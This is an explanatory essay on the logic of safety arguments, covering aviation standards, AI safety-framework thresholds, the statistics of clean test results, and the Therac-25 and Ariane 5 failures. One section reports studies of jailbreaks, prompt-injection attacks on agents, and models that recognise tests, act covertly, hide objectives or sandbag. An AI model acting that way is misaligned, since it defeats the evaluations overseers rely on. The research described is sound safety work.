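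Civil aviation provides the best record. Rushby calls modern airliners extraordinarily safe and existing practices "undeniably effective", but says we don't really know why. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, likewise say that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards work. Experienced companies, slowly changing designs and well-trained pilots could all partly explain the record. Nearly all airliner software goes through the same approval process, so there is hardly any software approved another way to compare it with.

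How much this matters depends on what the record is used to support. If an experienced company develops another airliner much like its last one, the record is good evidence that the new software will be low risk, whatever the reason for past success. For a pilotless air taxi, someone has to know which of the old practices kept risk low and whether they still apply. Rushby says the historical record may become less relevant as aircraft become more autonomous and more closely linked to ground systems.

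Experts disagree widely about how much confidence compliance deserves. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson write that for any given software safety standard, one could probably find a respected expert who would answer "None at all" and another who would answer "Beyond a reasonable doubt". The dispute is harder to resolve because companies often have legal and commercial reasons to keep secret how they comply. Holloway and Johnson want studies of how well existing standards have worked in practice, and new standards only after there is credible evidence for them.

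Critics of prescriptive rules can cite the North Sea. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain made offshore operators write safety cases that set out their own hazards and controls. Reportable accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. As with the boiler figures, though, other things changed too. Rushby favours safety cases but worries that only a few people will review each one, while a whole industry scrutinises a standard. He recommends rewriting standards as templates for safety cases, so that developers benefit from past lessons and can see what each requirement is for.

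### Thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

Several companies that develop advanced AI models have written rules for themselves, usually called safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, sets a threshold for each, and commits to safeguards for models that reach it. The developer can later report that a model has not reached a threshold, or that the required safeguards are in place. These are statements about compliance, and concluding from them that the risk is low requires further premises.

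OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" one for models that could open up new routes. A model below "High" may still add to the risk, only by less. A developer can even end up with more risk from a model below a threshold than from one above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unskilled attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a company's network without help, and that the threshold is a model that raises this to 10%. Model A raises it to 8%, so the developer releases it without special safeguards. Model B raises it to 12%, so the developer adds safeguards that deny its help to 95% of attackers. If 1,000 attackers try each model, the expected number of break-ins is

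model A: 1,000 × 0.08 = 80,

model B: 50 × 0.12 + 950 × 0.01 = 15.5.

Without either model there would be 10 break-ins. Model A does not reach the threshold and model B does, but model A adds 70 break-ins and model B adds 5.5.

"Not reached" can also mean only that nobody has shown that the model reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule this out. A developer with the same evidence and a different rule could have reported that the threshold had not been reached. (How much a negative test result supports is the subject of the next section.)

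Keeping a model below a framework's thresholds doesn't reduce the risk from capabilities the framework leaves out, just as meeting an incomplete specification doesn't reduce the risk from hazards it omits. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. The 2025 version does not, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. That may be sensible, but a report that a model is below every threshold no longer covers persuasion.

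Requirements can change while the risk stays the same. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A deployment that violates the framework one month could therefore comply with it the next. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a developer complies with this part of the act by following a document it wrote itself.

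Thresholds are still useful, because a developer that commits to one before training a model has less room to decide afterwards that an alarming result is acceptable, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word. But AI developers can't yet use the defence that works for airliners. The boiler codes grew out of decades of explosions, and DO-178 first appeared in 1982. The first AI frameworks date from 2023, and each new model may be able to do things its predecessors could not, so a good record with last year's models is weak evidence that the next one is safe. The developer has to argue for the missing premises directly: that the listed capabilities cover the main ways the model could cause severe harm, that the harm possible below the thresholds is acceptable, and that the safeguards work against people trying to get around them.

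## When "safe" means that no faults were found

Software can pass every test its developers thought of and still contain a fault that kills someone. The tester in the infusion pump example called the dosing software safe because the tests had found no faults in it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the tests were to find a fault if there was one.

### From a clean search to no harm

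An argument that starts from a clean test report and ends with unharmed patients takes three steps.

| Step | What the step needs | How it can fail for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The testers found no fault, so the software has none | A search that would very probably have found a fault | Nobody tested a change of rate during an extra dose |
| The software has no fault, so it will not fail | Working electronics, and use under the specified conditions | Electrical interference corrupts a stored number |
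| It will not fail, so it will not harm anyone | A specification that controls every significant hazard | A nurse types 50 instead of 5, and the pump delivers it |

The step to "no harm" fails for the same reasons as arguments from reliability or compliance. The step from "found none" to "has none" is specific to negative results.

In Greenwell and colleagues' example of an argument from ignorance, the claim that engineers have identified all credible hazards rests on the absence of evidence that any others pose a threat. The example includes no mention of a search for such evidence. They make an exception for arguments based on a "sufficiently-exhaustive search" that found nothing. The exception mattered in their own study, where one reviewer flagged a passage in the Swiss waste repository's safety case as an argument from ignorance, but both reviewers later agreed that its reasoning was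 not fallacious.

### How much a clean search lowers the chance of a fault

"Sufficiently exhaustive" can be made more precise. Call the probability that a search would find a fault, if there is one, its *detection power*. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(fault | clean search) = P(fault) × (1 − power) / [P(fault) × (1 − power) + P(no fault)].

Suppose that 30% of similar programs turned out to have a serious fault, so the engineers start with a probability of 0.3. A search with a power of 80% comes back clean:

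0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.08.

If the search had a power of only 20%, the result is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 0.26.

Both teams can truthfully write "we found no faults", but the weaker search has barely lowered the probability that a fault exists. To get that probability down to 0.01, the engineers would need a search with a nearly 98% chance of detecting a fault if there is one.

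Ten weak searches can add up to a strong one, but only if they miss different things. If ten independent searches each have a power of 20%, the chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, and the probability of a fault falls to about 0.04. If the team runs the same search ten times, the probability of a fault stays at 0.26.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Engineers can also leave faults out of the argument and estimate directly how often the software will fail. Suppose it fails with probability p each time a nurse enters a rate. The chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, this chance is 5% when

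(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003.

If p were any higher, a clean run would be even less likely, and statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0003. The bound is about 3/n for any large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Nurses on the ward enter a rate 20,000 times a year, and 20,000 × 0.0003 = 6, so ten thousand clean tests are compatible with nearly six wrong deliveries a year. If the hospital accepts at most 0.1 a year, p has to be below 0.000005, and the manufacturer needs about 600,000 clean tests.

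The tests also have to be independent. If the testers ran 100 scripts 100 times each, and the software always responds to a given script the same way, they have only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 0.03.

A more serious problem is that p refers to whatever mixture of situations the testers used. Suppose that one entry in 50 on the ward is a change of rate during an extra dose, that the software always gets this wrong, and that the testers never tried it. The software then fails 400 times a year on the ward and never on the bench. If the tests represent only a share c of real use, what they support is

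failure probability ≤ c × 3/n + (1 − c),

because the software might fail every time in the untested share. With c = 0.98 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.02. More tests of the same kind shrink only the first term, so even a billion of them would leave it at 0.02.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also call for representative tests, and add that nobody knew how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. They also warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so engineers can't assume that the earlier clean record applies to the repaired version. They have to show that the repair introduced no new fault, and the only way to be confident of that seems to be another long run without failures.

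### The limits for very low failure rates

Airliner systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that with tests alone would take three billion hours without such a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer by a different method. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that software will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

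t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. An observer can give it even odds of surviving another billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see one failure if it fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. The wait can be much shorter for slow systems that can be tested quickly. For example, it is 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a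 second. Flight control systems are not slow in this sense, because they receive ten or more inputs a second.

Some faults are also so rare that testing is unlikely to find them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A year of testing has a 0.02% chance of revealing such a fault, but a company with 10,000 copies in use would see the error about twice a year. "The software contains no faults" is therefore a much stronger claim than a hospital with one pump needs, and testing can't establish it.

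In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers let engineers simulate far more tests than in 1993. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results would detect a wrong one. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, while that of a newer reactor proposed for Britain needed 10⁻⁹, which would raise the number of failure-free demands required from about 30 million to about three billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4 while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

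Yet airliners are very safe, so testing can't be the only basis for trusting them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that engineers start with confidence from careful design, review and proof. If they are justifiably 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Without that confidence, n hours would give only even odds of another n. The regulator also needs assurance at first only for a few months with a few aircraft, not for the fleet's whole lifetime. The record from those months then supports the next period.

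The argument now depends mostly on the initial 95%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that proof and careful review mainly support a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults at all, and don't directly support a claim that it fails less than once in a given number of hours. Some engineers they respect think such probabilities are self-delusion and want better methods without numbers. But those engineers still have to explain why a system that passes their methods will have few accidents, which is a claim about frequency.

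### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Only 11 of the machines were in use.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build the Therac-20. That machine had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented a dangerous beam whatever the software did. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied more on software, including routines from the Therac-20.

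Those routines contained a fault that nobody had recognised. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and then not at all for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, the physicist there found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the same fault. Leveson and Turner call it only a nuisance on the Therac-20, because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

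Some invented figures show why the absence of injuries was such poor evidence about the software. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks stop all but one in 1,000 of these. In 100,000 treatments there will be, on average, ten dangerous set-ups but only 0.01 injuries, so the record will almost certainly be clean. That record is for the software and interlocks together, and without the interlocks the same software would injure about ten people.

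There is little evidence that AECL trusted the software because of the Therac-20's record. The company's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL did state that testing on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" had reduced programming errors. It then left any remaining software errors out of the calculation and gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

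The manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been representative and free of failures, the 3/n rule would only bound the failure rate at about one in 900 hours.

A clinic in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she needed "e" for electrons, then corrected it. She was experienced and typed fast. After such a quick edit, one part of the software could keep the settings for the old mode while another positioned the equipment for the new one, and it seems nothing checked that they matched. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he got between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

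The beam had overwhelmed the machine's radiation sensors, so the display showed an underdose. A log of the reported doses would therefore have contained no overdose.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April, and on 11 April it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist and the operator then worked out that the malfunction depended on the speed of editing. AECL's engineers still couldn't reproduce it until the physicist told them to type faster. A day of slow typing therefore had a detection power close to zero for this fault, however many treatments the engineers simulated.

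AECL also argued from a lack of reports. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, the company wrote that an overdose was impossible and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". But it knew about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July. The Yakima staff could not check the company's claim, and they stopped suspecting the machine. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration later observed that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. He concluded that designers must prevent such errors from having catastrophic results.

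### Negative results about AI

AI developers publish many negative results. For example, a model may fail to complete a set of hacking tasks in an evaluation, or a *red team*, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, may find no way past a safeguard. Reports that a model is below a framework's threshold are usually based on such results, as is the Google DeepMind safety case that a later section examines.

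Coverage is especially a problem when people attack the system on purpose. In January 2025, Anthropic reported on filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In an earlier test, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none had found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the filters for every forbidden question. In February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised version. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, and at least one of them had a universal jailbreak. The revised version refused fewer harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the first group missed. Still, anyone who had concluded from the first result that filters of this type had no universal jailbreak was proved wrong within weeks.

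The public held over 300,000 chats with the system. If none had broken it, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of about one in 100,000 on the rate of successful attacks. That bound would apply only to people who choose their attacks as those participants did, whereas someone who discovers a working method will use it every time and may publish it.

Results also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. The strongest attack from an existing test suite worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack worked 81%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Their attacks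 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*. If a model completes a task in 5% of attempts, it will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so a tester may record that it can't do the task. A criminal who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 0.994. Similarly, in the US AI Safety Institute's tests with hidden instructions, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the attackers had 25 attempts instead of one.

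Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. These models date from early 2025, and according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, the ability has become more common.

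Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model, such as hiding information from its user, from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But they also found that the models behaved better when they reasoned that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests are evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. If the model recognises every test, the results set no bound on how often it fails in real use.

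### Measuring the power of the search

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that negative results are normal scientific evidence. Doctors rely on clear scans because they know how often a scan misses a tumour. Testers can similarly measure their detection power by planting known faults. If colleagues plant 50 faults in a copy of the dosing software and the tests find 40, the estimated power is 80%, and this measured figure can replace the guess in the calculation that gave 0.08.

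AI researchers have begun to do this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data.

Three successes out of four suggest a power of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. A clean audit would therefore lower the same starting probability of 0.3 to somewhere between 0.26 and 0.003. Treating the teams as equal also hides the finding that matters most to an outside auditor, that the only team with an outsider's access failed.

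The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators got a more discouraging result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training the models further on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This matters less to a developer who wants to know what a model *can* do, because a higher score is useful either way.

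Planted faults measure only a test's power to find faults like them. If the colleagues who alter the dosing software never think of fast typing, the tests may find all 50 of their faults and still miss the one that killed the patients in Tyler. Researchers who train a model to hide a goal face the same difficulty, since a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find than one they planted. Measuring this power is still better than not measuring it, because critics can then dispute whether the planted faults were realistic, and somebody can plant better ones.

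Even a rough judgement of power can change a decision. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner's article, describes how AECL hired a consultant after the accidents to inspect four functions of the machine's software. The consultant found no path through the code that would make any of the four behave incorrectly. But AECL admitted in its report that, for two of them, the code was too complex and the time too short for much confidence in that result, and it fitted those two with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

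## Whether the claim concerns a component, a model, a system or a deployment

A software fault that blew fuses on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine killed patients on the Therac-25, because the manufacturer, AECL, had left out the circuits that kept the beam off. Whether the shared software was safe therefore depends on which machine it ran on. Switching from one system to another in this way can undermine an argument even if "safe" means "low risk of harm" throughout.

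### Four subjects and the evidence for each

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read prescriptions and suggest a rate for the infusion pump, which a nurse then enters. Its safety case could make claims about any of these:

| Subject | In the hospital | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A filter that blocks rates above a drug's maximum | The share of wrong rates it blocks |
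| Model | The trained network | How often it suggests a wrong rate |
| AI system | The network with its instructions, drug database and filter | How often a wrong rate reaches the screen |
| Deployment | That system on one ward, with its nurses and patients | How often a patient gets a wrong dose |

(The model is a component too, but developers so often make claims about it alone that it gets its own row.) Only the deployment includes patients, so the other measurements have to be combined into a claim about it:

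wrong doses = prescriptions × P(model errs) × P(filter misses the error) × P(nurse misses it too).

With invented figures of 20,000 prescriptions a year, one model error in 1,000, a filter that misses a tenth of errors and nurses who miss half, this gives

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 wrong dose a year.

But suppose the nurses' figure comes from a trial without the filter. The filter removes the obvious errors, and nurses who know about it may check less carefully. If they miss nine-tenths of the errors that get past it, 1.8 errors a year reach patients. Suppose also that 8 of the model's 20 yearly errors come from wrong entries in the drug database, which the filter also uses. The filter misses all 8 of these and a tenth of the other 12, so 9.2 errors reach the nurses and about 8.3 reach patients, even though every test report may have been accurate about the thing tested.

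Evidence that a deployment is safe doesn't show that the model in it is safe either. A ward may go a year without a wrong dose because its nurses catch all the model's errors, and the same model could do badly on a ward with fewer staff. Greenwell and colleagues call this mistake *fallacious division*, which is inferring that the parts have a property because the whole has it.

Readers can't tell from the word "system" alone what a claim is about. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that the system under assurance may be a model alone or an agent with its own software and guardrails, and that once developers add another protective layer, the combination can become the system for the next argument. The word "model" is no clearer. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell whether "model"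 included tools and memory.

### Safe regions and an unsafe airspace

Low risk in each part does not guarantee low risk in the whole, because harm can come from how the parts interact. This differs from a property such as being free of lead, which a pump has if none of its parts contains lead. In her column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of a valve with sharp edges. Smoothing the edges protects whoever handles the valve, but does nothing about the valve's role in a release of radiation from a nuclear plant.

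The preliminary safety case for European airspace, one of the three that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, proposed arguments for keeping the airspace as safe as it was while a single air traffic organisation replaced several. One argument went region by region to the conclusion that "the airspace is safe", and another started from rules for the whole airspace. Neither covered what happens between regions, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region, and both reviewers flagged this as fallacious composition.

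Suppose each region keeps its own aircraft at least 10 km apart. An aircraft 3 km west of a border and another 3 km east of it may be only 6 km apart, although neither region has broken its rule. If two neighbouring regions have ten aircraft each, there are 45 + 45 = 90 pairs within the regions and 10 × 10 = 100 pairs across the border, so the regional claims cover fewer than half of the pairs that could collide. Most of the cross-border pairs are far apart, but anyone arguing that the whole system is safe has to show that.

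Most of the gap would close if each region also kept its aircraft at least 5 km from the border until the neighbour had accepted them. Any two aircraft on opposite sides would then be at least 5 + 5 = 10 km apart. The handovers themselves would still need a safety argument.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

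An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and movement, and the main computer uses its data to steer. Ariane 5 had two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as that of the units on Ariane 4.

Before launch, the software worked out which way was down and which way was north. This alignment function was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team had to be able to restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that both rockets would have common software. The board presumes that they were following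 the usually good rule of not changing software that works well.

The function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The code converted this number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could cause an error, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

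They were right about Ariane 4, because the value could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the highest value on Ariane 4 was 10,000 (an invented figure) and the value is proportional to velocity, it could reach 50,000 on Ariane 5.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the standby unit hit the limit and shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. This turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, which triggered self-destruction.

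A standby unit is good protection against random hardware failures. If each unit independently fails on one flight in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. But these two ran the same code on the same flight, so a software error that stopped one would stop the other. In the car industry's terms, explained in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, this was a *common cause failure*. The main computer was working properly until it received bad data, so its failure was closer to a *cascading failure*, in which the failure of one part makes another fail.

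The units' hardware was healthy as well. They shut down because their specification required it after any such error, on the assumption that the error would come from a random fault and the other unit would take over.

The supplier had tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested them with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' requirements. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software stand-ins, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified. The board accepted the engineers' reasons as technically valid, but saw a "definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or previous use on Ariane 4. After the accident, simulations with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

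In the notation from the pump example, the faulty step was

L(reference system in Ariane 4), so L(reference system in Ariane 5).

Arguing that software is safe on Ariane 5 because it was safe on Ariane 4 applies the same property to a different system. The argument also needs the premise that Ariane 5 stays within the limits that made the software acceptable on Ariane 4. More Ariane 4 flights would not have established this, because Ariane 4 did not follow Ariane 5's trajectory.

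Leveson calls the software "perfectly safe" in Ariane 4 and concludes that only the whole system can be unsafe. The board blames specification and design errors in the software. Leveson and the board agree on the facts, but the board's conclusion could give readers the impression that the software was bad on any rocket.

### Component claims with their assumptions attached

The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits, which engineers could have compared with Ariane 5's trajectory. It did not tell engineers to stop reusing components.

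In the car industry, ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a *safety element out of context*, which is a part for use in several vehicles whose details the supplier may not know. The supplier assumes a vehicle, including its hazards and its connections to the part, and develops the part for that vehicle. The standard permits reuse of the part when "the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration" (quoted in *Certify the Uncertified*, 2022). ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by a function's limitations rather than by faults, has a similar procedure. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to path-planning software for cars.

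Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write the assumptions as contracts in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. A contract (A, G) means that the component guarantees G if its surroundings meet the assumptions A. The vehicle maker then has to show that A is true in this vehicle and that G is what this vehicle needs. So "the component is safe" becomes "if A, then G", which can be true before the component is installed in any vehicle.

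Their example is software that moves the arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a large bucket, to a stored position. The arm must stop within 0.04 radians of that position. The contract assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01, and the software's own output is accurate to 0.01. These tolerances add up to the 0.04 limit.

The researchers then put the software into two machines. The hydraulics on a giant loader don't meet the assumption, so the guarantee doesn't hold. This doesn't matter, because the machine works on closed sites at tasks that need little precision, where a badly placed arm isn't a hazard. A smaller loader often works outside construction sites and needs the guarantee, so its makers fit a better sensor and add a check that detects changes to the stored position.

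A failed assumption in another contract could cause harm. The software switches itself off if the arm takes too long to move, since a slow arm may mean that hydraulic oil is leaking and could catch fire. The contract assumes that the timer is set to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's full lifting time. The giant's arm takes 10 seconds, so 12 seconds is a valid setting. The small loader's arm takes 5 seconds, so its timer may be set to no more than 6. If an engineer copies the giant's setting to the small loader, the software may react to a leak 6 seconds later than the contract allows. The integration check only has to compare the setting with the upper limit, and 12 is greater than 1.2 × 5.

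Such checks catch an assumption only if somebody wrote it down where the integrator will look. On Ariane 5, the partners had agreed to leave the horizontal bias unprotected, but the board found no justification for that decision in the source code. The volume of documentation also hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

The developer of a language model also supplies a product without knowing where it will end up. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. Their main concern is misuse, and their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a malicious page. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm comes from the linked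 page, whose contents aren't available to the model that writes the email.

Suppose a model gets 10,000 requests for emails like this, and 10 of them come from criminals. If the criminals' requests look the same as the honest ones, the model has to refuse the same share, q, of both. It then stops 10q criminals and turns away 9,990q honest users, which is 999 honest users per criminal for any q above zero. Better training can't improve that ratio, because the requests don't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

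They apply the same reasoning to disinformation, since someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it, and proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users. Verification would supply some of the missing context, but the paper, despite its title, describes the idea as a high-level proposal.

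Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. Their supporting claim that information about pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard part was the laboratory work, has not held up well. By 2025, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Google DeepMind was warning that a coming revision of its model could give novices critical help, and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in taking stricter precautions. Developers still can't rely on a model to identify who is asking, but the information it can provide now matters more.

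Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that intervening on the model sometimes makes sense and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two titles contradict each other, but the papers mostly don't, because they use "model property" in different senses. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a model has a level of risk before someone specifies its use. Cullen claims that changing the model can be a good way to reduce risk. Both can be true, just as better brake pads make a car safer even though a pad on a shelf has no accident rate. Narayanan and Kapoor also say explicitly that testing and training models for safety is not useless.

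*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that a simpler model built for the purpose is the logical choice for many safety-critical uses. That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing dosing software, but it doesn't help a government assess how a new general-purpose model will affect the risk of attacks.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name these two concerns in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. "Downstream" safety is about a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. "Upstream" safety is about matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make bombs. An argument can go wrong by offering upstream evidence for a downstream conclusion. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security",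 similarly warns against sliding from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

### Hazards that follow the model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone who downloads them can run the model without those protections or train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. A safety claim about the company's own service doesn't cover these uses, so the company needs a claim that covers every deployment people are likely to create, including those with the safeguards removed.

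It is better to base such a claim on what a model cannot do than on what it refuses to do, because a user can remove a refusal more easily than add a missing ability. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. So even a claim that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge holds only if the user doesn't supply that knowledge.

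Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that releasing weights always makes much difference. They want developers to assess the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. They report that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues for openness where people can manage the risks responsibly, rather than for or against all release.

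A single fault in a model can also cause harm in many deployments. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a consensus that safety depends on context, and it contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of vehicles that all act unsafely because of the same flaw in their decision-making AI. If 1,000 hospitals use one model, each may find its own risk acceptable, but none of their safety cases will cover all 1,000 getting wrong rates at once.

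### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates models and systems separately. According to its preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

The act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. A system that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that uses the same model to suggest recipes generally doesn't. If a company turns a general-purpose system into a tool for screening applicants, the act treats that company as the provider of a high-risk system, and the company takes on the provider's duties, including making the safety argument.

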